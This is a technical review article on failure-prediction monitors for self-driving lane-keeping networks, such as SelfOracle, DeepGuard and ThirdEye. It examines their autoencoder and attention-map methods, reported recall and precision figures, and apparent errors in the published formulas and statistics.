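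*Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020), a two-page summary for a conference poster, contains a different error. It reports that the variational autoencoder predicted 589 of 765 failures, with 84 false alarms out of 765. These counts look like the published percentages multiplied by 765, the number of recorded failures. But the experiment scored 526 failures, and the false positive rate applies to safe windows, of which there were thousands. The summary's counts give a precision of 88%, about three times the 28% in the full paper.

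Later work sometimes mixes the settings too. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) quotes the 77% as background but compares its own method with SelfOracle's results for DAVE-2 at the 1% setting, where the best recall is 55%. The method uses an image generator to alter a frame, for instance by adding snow, and checks whether the steering stays about the same. Its best version reached 71.9% recall with a 15.0% false positive rate. On the same network at the 5% setting, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder reached 76.0% recall with a 13.4% false positive rate. The newer method's precision is higher, 66% against 33%, but it was tested on only 480 safe windows, against 2,274 for SelfOracle, which left fewer chances for false alarms. Studies that ran the monitors side by side, such as *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours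 in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), give better evidence that other methods outperform SelfOracle.

### "Up to six seconds in advance"

The researchers measured the 77% with a fixed reaction time of 50 frames. The six-second figure comes from a separate analysis, in which they varied the reaction time and plotted the area under the precision-recall curve for each value. The area fell only slightly as the reaction time grew to 60 frames, which is six seconds at ten frames a second and 4.6 seconds at thirteen. They don't report what share of failures the monitor predicted with a reaction time of 60 frames.

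Stocco and Calzana had expected prediction to get much harder further ahead of the failure, so the small decline surprised them. They attribute it to the test tracks, which always contained a fairly high level of anomaly that by design increased continuously and smoothly. They warn that the result "must be taken with care" for this reason.

The intensity of rain or snow changes slowly on a 60-second loop. In six seconds it changes by only a tenth of its full range if the loop covers just the rise, or a fifth if it covers the rise and fall. The image six seconds before a crash therefore shows almost the same weather as the image one second before it, and a monitor that reacts to weather gives both a similar score. The long lead time mostly reflects how long the car had already been driving in bad conditions, and does not mean that the autoencoder could tell six seconds ahead that the car would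 miss a particular bend.

A drive into a sudden bank of fog would test lead time better, because the monitor would have nothing unusual to detect until the fog appeared. The experiment had no such drives, since the extension changes weather and light only gradually.

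## What has been tried since to improve the autoencoder monitor?

SelfOracle raised about five false alarms for every two correct ones. Most of the false alarms came in weather the car could handle, and the alarms never changed what the car did. Researchers have since retrained the autoencoder on images from later drives, connected the alarm to the brakes, and compared image features instead of pixels. Some of the reported gains are large, but none of this work has clearly reduced SelfOracle's main weakness, its false alarms in mild rain and fog.

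### Retraining on frames the car handled well

An autoencoder reconstructs common images well and rare ones badly, so an unusual stretch of track can trigger an alarm even in sunshine. *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) attributes the false alarms in normal weather to this imbalance. Retraining the autoencoder on frames from everyday driving can help, and these frames are easy to collect. They can't be used to retrain the driving network because their correct steering angles are unknown, but an autoencoder needs only the images.

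The method looks for frames on which the monitor raises an alarm although the car is driving well. One of its two ways of judging the driving is by the car's distance from the centre of the road. On the Lake track, a frame is a likely false alarm if its reconstruction error is above 318 (pixel values here probably run from 0 to 255) and the car is within 1.5 metres of the centre. On the narrower Jungle track, the distance limit is half a metre.

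The other measure is the driving network's uncertainty, which Stocco and Tonella estimate with dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If dropout stays on during driving, the network gives a slightly different steering angle each time it processes the same frame. They processed each frame 128 times and treated a small variance in the angles as a sign that the network was confident. Each measure identified more than 90% of the false alarms in sunny weather.

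In an earlier version of the method, they added copies of these frames to the training set and removed some of the well-copied ones. The newer version leaves the set as it is and weights each image by its reconstruction error. If *e*ᵢ is the error of image *i* before retraining and *d* is the error during retraining, the autoencoder minimises

Σ *e*ᵢ · *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′).

An image that the old autoencoder copied four times worse than another therefore counts four times as much.

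They tested the method on DAVE-2, with a separate variational autoencoder for each of the three Udacity tracks. This table shows the results for weighted retraining with the dropout measure, averaged over the tracks:

| Numbers in the code | False-alarm frames in sunshine, before | After | Recall in rain, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 72 | 48% | 52% |
| 4 | 129 | 29 | 73% | 80% |
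| 8 | 155 | 11 | 78% | 92% |
| 16 | 149 | 11 | 73% | 91% |

With the distance measure, the largest autoencoder's false alarms fell from 149 to 3 and its recall rose to 91%. Recall here is the share of failures predicted three seconds ahead, in rain that grew heavier until the car failed. Results were similar for predictions one to three seconds ahead and got worse beyond four.

The drop in false alarms depends on the threshold. Stocco and Tonella measured it with the threshold from before retraining, but their method also includes setting a new threshold afterwards to give the desired false-alarm rate. With a new threshold at the same 5% setting, about 5% of normal frames would again exceed it, so any benefit would have to come as higher recall. Part of the drop may also come from extra training, since the retrained autoencoders had up to 50 more passes through the data. The experiment did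 not include an autoencoder trained for those extra passes without the weights or the rebalancing.

The rise in recall is harder to explain. With a fixed threshold, the retrained autoencoder must have copied rainy images worse than before, perhaps because it had specialised further in sunny ones. The two monitors also may not have faced the same failures. After retraining, every recall figure for the Jungle track is a multiple of 4%, which suggests 25 failures, whereas the earlier figures fit 22. With so few failures, detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by about four points.

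The best precision, around 90%, isn't comparable with SelfOracle's 28%. Stocco and Tonella counted false alarms only in sunny drives, not in mild rain.

### Can the monitor learn danger as normal?

A monitor that keeps learning from new driving data could learn that heavy rain is normal and stop warning about it. The method guards against this mainly by checking the driving. If the car is far from the centre or the driving network is uncertain, the method stores the frame separately and doesn't train the monitor on it. If the car keeps failing, its engineers are supposed to take it out of service and retrain the driving network.

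The distance check only covers the present moment, though. If the rain thickens while the car holds the middle of a straight road, every frame passes the check and the monitor can learn from all of them, even if the car then misses the next bend. Weighting by reconstruction error makes this worse, because the frames with the heaviest rain get the most weight. Dropout doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a network can give consistent but wrong answers. One remedy would be to hold frames back for several seconds and discard them if a failure follows.

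Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that a monitor may become less sensitive if the car behaves reasonably on images that should count as anomalies. They write that this did not happen in their experiments, but it could hardly have happened, because they retrained only on sunny drives on the same tracks and used rain only for testing. To test the safeguard, they needed to retrain on frames from light rain and then measure recall in heavy rain. That would also have shown whether the method reduces false alarms in light rain, which would be its most useful effect.

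*EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from simulated scenarios instead. It combines signals from several modules of the driving system into a collision-risk score, and each round of training uses new scenarios chosen based on the monitor's current weaknesses. In a simulator, engineers know how each scenario ended, so they don't have to guess from the car's confidence whether a frame was safe. But the monitor learns only from the kinds of collision the simulator can produce.

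### DeepGuard: from alarm to brakes

Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, let the reconstruction error control the car. They used the SelfOracle version of the Udacity simulator, the same three driving networks and tracks, and 120,624 sunny training images. A simple forecasting model predicts the next reconstruction error from a weighted sum of the previous ones, so that the system can react to a rising trend. The size of the error then decides the response:

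| Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.059 | Let the car recover by itself; above 0.055, warn the driver that it is leaving the lane |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | Also reduce speed |
| 0.069 and above | Brake to a stop, switch off autonomous driving and hand over to the driver |

DeepGuard's error limits for different responses are close together. The curve that Stocco and Calzana fitted to SelfOracle's errors in normal driving had a standard deviation of about 0.010. If DeepGuard's errors vary as much, the limit for doing nothing and the limit for an emergency stop are about two standard deviations apart. Hussain and colleagues also use the same limits for different autoencoders, although the normal error depends on the autoencoder.

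The variational autoencoder gave the best recall, which the paper rounds to 93%, 83% and 80%:

| Driving network | Predicted by DeepGuard | SelfOracle's recall | DeepGuard's false positive rate | DeepGuard's precision | Share of predicted failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 120 of 128 (93.8%) | 81% | 9% | 26% | 91% |
| DAVE-2 | 184 of 220 (83.6%) | 76% | 15% | 37% | 88% |
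| Epoch | 207 of 259 (79.9%) | 76% | 13% | 40% | 89% |

Hussain and colleagues compare their 93% on Chauffeur with SelfOracle's 77%, but the 77% is the total over all three networks. Their SelfOracle figures are identical to those Stocco and Calzana published, so they come from different drives with different failures. The two monitors have about the same false positive rates, which probably understate how long the alarm is on in the same way. On Chauffeur, the number of safe windows ranges from 3,579 to 5,833 depending on the autoencoder, as it would if the scoring dropped repeated alarms.

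It's also unclear what DeepGuard's recall measures. One of the paper's tables labels the same percentages "prediction of injected anomalies", and the definition of a miss refers to anomalous driving conditions and doesn't require a crash. If some of the counted events were only bad weather, the figures are weaker evidence that the monitor predicts crashes than SelfOracle's are.

The prevention rates are the more original result. Averaged over three types of autoencoder, the guards prevented 89% of the predicted failures on Chauffeur and 87% on both DAVE-2 and Epoch. If the recall figures do refer to failures, the guards with the variational autoencoder prevented about 85% of all failures, predicted or not, on Chauffeur, 74% on DAVE-2 and 71% on Epoch.

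Hussain and colleagues give no counts behind these percentages and don't explain how they identified a prevented failure. This is hard to do, because when a guard works, there is no crash to confirm that the alarm was right. On these figures, between 60% and 74% of the alarms weren't followed by a failure even without a guard, so a safe drive after an alarm is weak evidence that the guard prevented a crash. A convincing test would repeat each drive with the guards on and off, in the same weather, and compare the number of crashes. The rate is also hard to interpret because the mildest response, "self-healing", means that the car drives out of the bad patch unaided. If the 89% includes such cases, it counts as prevented some crashes that were never going to happen.

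Braking to a stop early enough would prevent nearly every lane-keeping failure, even when the monitor is wrong about the danger. The paper doesn't report how often the car stops for no reason, which matters because an unnecessary emergency stop on a real road can cause a collision. The simulated track has no traffic, so this couldn't happen there.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

DeepRoad, the baseline in the SelfOracle study, compared image features but predicted only a third of the failures. Much stronger image networks now exist. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision foundation models: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. These networks learn general-purpose features from very large and varied image collections.

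Each model turns an image into a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers. The researchers compared five ways of judging whether a new list resembles those of the training images. One measures its similarity to every training list, and another its similarity to their average. A third draws a boundary around the training lists. The last two estimate how densely the training lists fill the region around the new one. One of these uses a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, and the other uses a normalising flow, a reversible network that maps the lists onto a standard bell-shaped distribution.

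In most tests, the familiar images were street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and the unfamiliar ones contained unusual objects, bad weather or Indian roads. The tests on real fog, night, rain and snow added clear-weather images from a second dataset to the familiar set. Grounding DINO with a normalising flow did best overall. Keser and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. With the larger version of Grounding DINO, that share was 2% at night, 4% in snow, 8% in fog and 35% in rain. It was 36% in thin artificial fog and 0% in thick artificial fog.

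The benchmark also includes autoencoders, which did badly on images with artificial rain. Their area under the ROC curve was between 0.52 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. But Keser and colleagues used only the autoencoder's code, as another list of features, and didn't score the reconstruction error, so they didn't test SelfOracle's method.

The benchmark has no lane-keeping network or moving car, so it can't show whether these monitors predict crashes. Its closest test uses segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The networks were trained on Cityscapes and tested on Indian roads. When the monitor kept only the quarter of images most like the training data, the average overlap between predicted and correct areas rose from 43.6% to 49.4% for one network. Familiar images produced fewer errors, but a gain of about six points is small for discarding three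 quarters of the data.

A more sensitive detector could even be a worse crash monitor, because it would raise more alarms in fog too thin to make the car fail. It would also be slower. The larger Grounding DINO model took 61 milliseconds per full-size image, while SelfOracle's autoencoders took 3 milliseconds on much smaller images.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, measured more directly how well unusual features predict errors. They studied the internal features of LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. A score measuring the unusualness of these features predicted large map errors with an area under the ROC curve of 0.64 to 0.73. A monitor trained on examples of the errors reached 0.78 with the same kind of features, and one given only LaneSegNet's finished map reached 0.83. For VAD, a network that plans the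 car's path, internal features gave 0.87, while the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path gave 0.92. Adding internal features to these simpler inputs did not detectably improve prediction for either network.

Neither network is a lane-keeping network, but the lane-keeping studies lack this comparison. The SelfOracle, DeepGuard and retraining experiments include no monitor that uses only the steering angle and speed, so they can't show how much the camera images add.

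### Reconstruction error on a physical car

In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a variational autoencoder on a small physical car, a Donkey Car driven around an indoor track about 20 metres long. They trained the autoencoder only on normal drives and tested it with four problems: darkness, blur, random errors in the steering and throttle commands, and processing delays with frozen images. Its reconstruction error separated problem drives from normal ones with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for a score based on image features and 0.59 for one that combined steering patterns with a model's uncertainty about the car's motion.

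The error also rose with faulty steering (0.81), although each camera image on its own looked normal. Mao and colleagues explain that the fault pushes the car off its usual path until the camera's view becomes unusual. Their measure compares whole sets of frames and doesn't show how early the error rose, so the warning may still come late.

One later method uses the reconstruction error to adjust the confidence of a safety prediction, rather than as an alarm. A separate network predicts the probability that the car will still be close enough to the centre of the track a set number of frames later. The method then divides the log-odds of that prediction by a number that grows with the error. If that number is 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. Across four problems, the average gap between predicted and actual safety was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method. Nearly all the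 benefit of the anomaly scores came from the reconstruction error, and adding a steering-based score made no significant difference.

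## How does an attention map become a warning?

ThirdEye, the monitor that Stocco and colleagues built, scores an attention map computed from the driving network, so its score can depend on which network is steering, unlike the reconstruction error of a camera image. They expect unusual maps to accompany unexpected and possibly dangerous conditions. In their example, a map from normal driving has two bright clusters on the edges of the lane. In a map from a few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of the brightness has moved to the background.

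### The gradient of the steering angle

An attention map of this kind is a gradient. For each number in the image, it gives the rate at which the steering angle would change if that number alone rose slightly:

*h*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*,

where *f* is the driving network and *x* is the image. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, computes all these rates in one backward pass, so engineers can add the monitor to a finished network without retraining it. A positive value means that brightening the pixel would turn the car further right, and a negative value means further left. A value near zero means that a small change in the pixel would make almost no difference.

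*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the simple case of *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so the map consists of the function's weights and is the same for every input. In a network like DAVE-2, the image determines which internal units are active, so the gradient differs from one image to the next.

A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which isn't quite the same as importance. A lane line may be so clear that making it slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the network's output. Its gradient is then near zero, even though the car would go wrong if the line disappeared.

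### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that much of the speckle comes from meaningless local variation in the gradient. They added noise to one photograph in small steps, always too little for a person to see. The network classified every image correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply from step to step.

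Their remedy is to add random noise to the image several times, compute a map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

*ĥ*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(*x* + noise),

where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. ThirdEye uses *n* = 20 copies and a noise level of 20%, which means that *σ* is 20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest values. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, *σ* is 51, which makes the picture visibly grainy.

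Stocco and colleagues write that they took both settings from the SmoothGrad paper. In that paper, Smilkov and colleagues recommend 10 to 20% noise and report little change in the maps beyond 50 copies, so ThirdEye's noise is at the top of their range and its number of copies is on the low side. Smilkov and colleagues chose these values by eye, on photographs of things like gazelles, because nobody knows what the correct map for an image is. Their experiments don't show that the settings suit a steering network, which probably never trained on images this grainy.

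With 20 copies, the random part of the map shrinks by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). Two maps of the same frame will still differ slightly, which adds some noise to any score that compares one frame with the next.

### Three scores

ThirdEye reduces each map to one number in one of three ways. For a map with width *W*, height *H* and *C* colour channels, the first score is the average value:

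average score = (1/*WHC*) Σ *h*ₜ[*i*][*j*][*c*].

The second score is meant to pick up maps that change a lot from frame to frame, which Stocco and colleagues take as a sign that the network is not confident:

change score = (1/*WHC*) Σ (*h*ₜ[*i*][*j*][*c*] − *h*ₜ₋₁[*i*][*j*][*c*]).

The third score applies SelfOracle's method to the maps. It is the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder that compresses each map to only two numbers and is trained on maps from normal driving.

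### From scores to an alarm

ThirdEye divides the drive into non-overlapping one-second windows and scores each one by the mean or maximum of its frame scores. It then fits a gamma curve to the window scores from normal driving, as SelfOracle does with its errors, and sets the threshold at the curve's 95th percentile. It raises an alarm when a window's score is above the threshold. Unlike SelfOracle, ThirdEye fits the curve to the same kind of score that it compares with the threshold. In the experiments, the normal scores came from three sunny laps by the unmodified DAVE-2, one for each group of tests.

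A window's score can change a lot depending on whether it is the mean or the maximum of its frames' scores. If nine frames score 0.40 and one scores 0.70, the mean is 0.43 and the maximum is 0.70. Stocco and colleagues introduce the windows to reduce the effect of single odd frames, but the maximum does the opposite by letting one odd frame set the score of the whole window. The false-alarm rate doesn't necessarily rise, since the maxima of the sunny windows also raise the threshold. Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects oppose each other and that only an experiment can show which is stronger. In their experiment, the maximum worked better.

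### The formulas on four pixels

We can check the first two scores by hand on a map with four pixels, two at the top for the background and two at the bottom for the road. In the first frame all the influence is on the road, and in the second it is weaker and more scattered, as Stocco and colleagues expect before a failure.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
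| First frame | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Second frame | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Change | +0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Size of the change, ignoring the sign | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The average score falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The change score, as printed, is the difference between the two averages, −0.15. This holds for maps of any size, because averaging the differences gives the difference of the averages.

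The printed formula therefore can't measure change as Stocco and colleagues intend. If all the influence moved from the road to the background, so that the second map's values were 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, every pixel would have changed, but the average would still be 0.40 and the change score would be zero. Averaging the pixel differences without their signs would give 0.8, which reflects the size of the shift.

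The formula is also incompatible with the gamma curve, which covers only positive numbers. Over a whole drive, the signed changes add up to the last average minus the first. If the average falls from 0.40 to 0.25 over 400 steps, the mean change is −0.0004. Over a normal lap the changes must nearly cancel, so many of them are negative. Yet Stocco and colleagues say they chose the gamma curve because the scores are "strictly positive". Taking the maximum of each window would hide most of the negative values, since the average rarely falls in every frame for a full second. But they also tested the change score with the mean of each window, and many of those means would be negative.

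Most likely, the experiments used the size of each change and the formula lost its absolute-value bars in print. But Stocco and colleagues also show the signed version in their conference slides. *ADS Testing with Attention* (Prazeres, 2023), a dissertation by one of ThirdEye's developers, repeats it and notes two pages later that the gamma curve applies only to positive numbers. The README for the released code, *ASE 2022*, names a script that calculates the average and change scores but doesn't describe the calculation, so only the script itself would settle the question. If the script uses signed changes, ThirdEye's second score detects sudden rises in the average and would miss influence that moves from the road to the sky without changing in total.

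### High or low in bad driving?

The average score has a different problem, because its alarm rule contradicts the reasoning behind it. Stocco and colleagues expect strong, concentrated values in normal driving and weaker, scattered ones in bad driving, so the average should drop before a failure. Their introduction also describes the alarm as a response to falling scores. But in the experiments, an alarm sounds only when the score is high. By that rule, the fall from 0.40 to 0.25 in the example would make the driving look safer than normal.

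The software that computes the maps may explain this. ThirdEye uses the open-source library tf-keras-vis, which by default normalises each map and drops the colour channels, according to the library's *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*. If normalising means rescaling each map so that its largest value is 1, the four-pixel maps become 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0.75, 0, 1, 0.75, with averages of 0.50 and 0.625. The score then rises as the influence spreads out, so an alarm for high values makes sense.

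This is only an inference, since Stocco and colleagues don't mention normalisation. If it's right, the average score measures how evenly the image's influence on the steering is spread over the pixels, not how strong it is, because doubling every gradient would leave the score unchanged. The score would also depend heavily on the strongest pixel. Without a cap on the gradients, a single pixel with twice the previous maximum would halve the normalised value of every other pixel. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have much higher gradients than the rest, and they capped them at the 99th percentile because the maps could otherwise come out almost entirely black. Stocco and colleagues describe no such cap.

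Gradients of opposite sign can cancel in an average. Brightening the left edge of the road might turn the car right, for example, while brightening the right edge might turn it left. The signed average would be proportional to how much the steering changes when every pixel gets slightly brighter, so it would measure sensitivity to lighting. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of photographs by ignoring the signs, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. ThirdEye's average scores are all positive, so it probably ignores the signs too.

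### Two forerunners from 2019

Two groups had already looked for signs of trouble in the attention maps of steering networks. Both used VisualBackProp, a method developed for NVIDIA's PilotNet that doesn't need gradients. The driving network processes the image once, and the method averages the filter outputs within each convolutional layer. It then enlarges the deepest layer's average, multiplies it pixel by pixel with the average from the layer before, and repeats this with each earlier layer until the map is the size of the image.

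Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from these maps. Their dataset was 54,000 frames from one front camera. An accurate driving network makes too few errors to learn from, so they deliberately trained PilotNet badly before collecting its maps and errors. The second network had the same design as PilotNet and learned only after they copied PilotNet's convolutional layers into it.

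They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe and measured the share of unsafe frames that the second network caught. For comparison, they also trained it on the camera images instead of the maps.

| Steering-wheel angle | Caught from attention maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 degrees | 42% | 18% |
| 30 to 60 degrees | 56% | 51% |
| 60 to 90 degrees | 68% | 68% |

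The maps helped a lot on gentle curves and not at all on the sharpest ones. These shares are hard to interpret, however, because Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rates. They also scored recorded frames rather than a moving car. Their method needs the correct steering angle for every training frame, whereas ThirdEye needs only data from normal driving.

Chen and colleagues' method was closer to ThirdEye's third score, because it trained an autoencoder on attention maps. They argued that an autoencoder for raw images also has to learn details such as the shapes of clouds and the colours of shop signs, which shouldn't affect the steering. The driving network's attention map should already have filtered these out.

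They trained on real road images from Mountain View, California, and tested on 500 more of these and 500 images from a model car's indoor track. They compared each map with its copy using the index of local structure instead of squared error. Maps of the road images averaged about 0.7 out of 1 and maps of the indoor images almost 0, and the monitor flagged all the indoor ones. Squared error separated the two sets of maps less clearly, and it did even worse on the original images.

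A California road and an indoor race track are easy to tell apart, and no car crashed in this test either. In a second test, more relevant to ThirdEye, Chen and colleagues added noise to the road images and computed new maps. Squared error couldn't separate the noisy maps from the clean ones, but the similarity index could, though less clearly than in the first test because the lane markings were still visible. ThirdEye's third score nevertheless uses squared error, and Stocco and colleagues don't compare it with the index.

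### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

ThirdEye's advantage over SelfOracle depends on the attention map reflecting what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some kinds of attention map don't do this. These maps can look convincing only because they trace the edges in the picture, as an edge detector does without any training.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, either progressively from the output layer backwards or in one layer at a time, and compares the new map with the original. The second trains the same network on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn any real connection between images and answers, and compares the resulting map with that of the properly trained network. If the two maps are nearly the same, they can't show what the network has learned. They conclude that methods that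 fail these tests are inadequate for tasks such as finding outliers in the data, which is close to what a monitor does.

The objection probably doesn't apply to SmoothGrad. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the clearest failures were Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad averages unmodified gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the random-weights test and found that every method that uses unmodified gradients responded to it.

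Multiplying the gradient by the image can also produce a misleading map, because a sharp edge in the image can appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows an example with a network trained on random labels. The gradient multiplied by the image still showed the handwritten 3 from the input, but the paper's modified method removed it. ThirdEye's published formulas don't include this multiplication.

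The risk may be greater for the two forerunners, because VisualBackProp builds its map from filter outputs, and even random filters often respond to edges. Chen and colleagues made a comparison much like the shuffled-labels test. They trained one network on real steering angles and another on random ones, and showed the resulting maps for one image as evidence that the method picks out learned features such as the edge of the road. One image is weak evidence, but few studies of monitors include any such comparison.

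Researchers still use these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the random-weights test on a newer type of image classifier. But passing is only a minimum requirement. The 2021 study found that the result depends on how the researcher randomises the weights, and suggested that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could therefore change a lot just because it got noisier.

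Stocco and colleagues report neither test for DAVE-2, but their mutants serve a similar purpose, since a mutant drives the same sunny roads with different weights. But a map that depends on the weights doesn't necessarily reveal bad steering. Suppose a fault in the last layer adds five degrees to every steering angle. The car would pull to the right, but adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so on any given frame all three ThirdEye scores would match the healthy network's. The scores could change only once the car had drifted far enough to change the camera image.

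The opposite error is also possible, because a mutant's maps may differ from the original network's on every frame, including those where it steers well. Since the threshold comes from the original network, the alarm might sound almost constantly and "predict" every failure without distinguishing a dangerous bend from a harmless one. Stocco and colleagues come close to describing this when they explain why ThirdEye predicts mutants' failures equally well from one to three seconds ahead, writing that these cars are "always characterized by a relatively high proportion of uncertainty". A more informative test would set each mutant's threshold using stretches of road that it drove safely.

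## Which predicts more failures, the autoencoder or the attention map?

Two studies have compared SelfOracle and ThirdEye on recordings of the same drives, and ThirdEye predicted more of the failures both times, with 99% against SelfOracle's 86% in 2022 and 88% against 79% in 2024. On the F3 score, which also takes false alarms into account, ThirdEye led by 85% to 57% in 2022 but trailed by 66% to 75% in 2024.

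Most of that reversal comes from changes in the scoring. ThirdEye outperforms SelfOracle most consistently on badly trained driving networks in sunshine, where SelfOracle has little to detect until the car is already leaving its lane. In bad weather, neither monitor is consistently better.

### Snow, fog and faulty networks

Stocco and colleagues used 71 one-lap drives by DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator, during which the car failed 349 times. The drives fall into three groups:

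- **Severe weather:** 21 drives from the SelfOracle study, with rain, fog, snow and a day-night cycle that also darkens the scene.
- **Milder weather:** 30 drives in rain, fog or snow under the normal bright sky, each at ten intensities from 10% to 100%.
- **Mutants:** 20 drives in sunshine, with deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2 at the wheel.

The mutants caused 66% of the failures, about 230 in 20 laps. That is roughly a dozen per lap, compared with two or three in the weather drives. A network that leaves the road that often in sunny weather would fail any ordinary test before anyone added a monitor to it.

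The mutants came from a tool that Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) describe in *DeepCrime*. They took three collections of real faults in neural-network software, left out those that crash the program, and derived 35 ways of spoiling a training run from the rest. The tool implements 24 of them, such as deleting part of the training data, attaching wrong labels or setting an unsuitable learning rate. The network then trains from scratch with the fault in place. Since two networks trained without a fault also differ by chance, Humbatova and colleagues train the original and the mutant 20 times each and count the mutant as different only if the gap is statistically significant and at least of medium size.

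These mutants are fairly realistic by the standards of the field. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared mutants with real bugs from four public collections. Mutants made before training, which is DeepCrime's method, resembled the real bugs more closely than mutants made by altering a trained network. However, a DeepCrime mutant contains one fault, while real programs often contain several. According to *TensorMutation* (2026), 54 of 67 reproduced real faults include at least one type that a selection of 11 DeepCrime operators imitates. Both studies cover neural networks in general, so they don't show that the faults of a DAVE-2 mutant are typical of steering networks.

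### Where the 98% comes from

ThirdEye has three ways of scoring an attention map and two ways of combining the scores within a one-second window, so Stocco and colleagues tested six versions. The best version scored the change between consecutive maps and took the maximum score in each window. This table compares it with SelfOracle, which also used the maximum, at the 5% false-alarm setting. The figures are percentages, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before each failure.

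| Drives | ThirdEye precision | ThirdEye recall | ThirdEye F3 | SelfOracle precision | SelfOracle recall | SelfOracle F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | 30 | 100 | 80 | 23 | 87 | 33 |
| Milder weather | 34 | 96 | 80 | 23 | 98 | 69 |
| Mutants | 69 | 100 | 96 | 48 | 74 | 69 |
| Average | 44 | 99 | 85 | 31 | 86 | 57 |

According to the paper's abstract, ThirdEye predicts 98% of misbehaviours up to three seconds in advance. This figure is the best version's recall in the window three seconds before the failure, averaged over the three groups (100%, 94% and 100%). SelfOracle's recall at that distance was 75%, which gives the "30% increase" in the introduction. The 85% advantage claimed in the introduction for predicting the mutants' failures compares 100% with 54%, also at three seconds. Averaged over all three distances, ThirdEye's lead on mutants is 35%.

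Each group counts equally in the averages, although the mutants caused two thirds of the failures. If every failure counted equally, SelfOracle's recall would fall to about 80% and ThirdEye's would stay near 99%.

The choice between maximum and mean greatly affected both monitors. With the mean, ThirdEye's change score reached a recall of 67% and an F3 of 61%, while SelfOracle reached a recall of 61% and an F3 of 39%. The original SelfOracle study tested only the mean, so the 2022 comparison included a stronger version of SelfOracle than the original study did.

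Stocco and colleagues picked ThirdEye's best version after comparing all six on the same failures, so its 99% is slightly optimistic. The effect is probably small, because the version that scores maps by reconstruction error also reached an F3 of 85%, with a recall of 96%.

### Why SelfOracle misses faulty networks

A mutant drives on the same sunny road that the autoencoder learned to reconstruct. In one example from the 2022 study, a mutant missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose above the threshold a few seconds before that. SelfOracle's reconstruction error crossed its threshold only once the car was off the road and the camera no longer showed a normal view.

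Recall at different distances from the failure fits this explanation. These are the shares of the mutants' failures that each monitor predicted in 2022:

| Monitor | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, maximum | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| SelfOracle, maximum | 97% | 70% | 54% |
| SelfOracle, mean | 59% | 9% | 3% |

With the mean, SelfOracle predicted more than half of the failures one second ahead and almost none three seconds ahead. It was probably reacting to the car's drift. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres in that last second, so a warning would leave little time to act.

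ThirdEye computed its scores for the mutants from their own attention maps, so it had access to the fault itself. Its recall hardly changes with distance, so either it detects failures early or its alarm was on for much of the lap. The plot of the missed bend shows distinct spikes shortly before the failure, which suggests the alarm was not always on, but the plot covers only one failure.

### Which false alarms count

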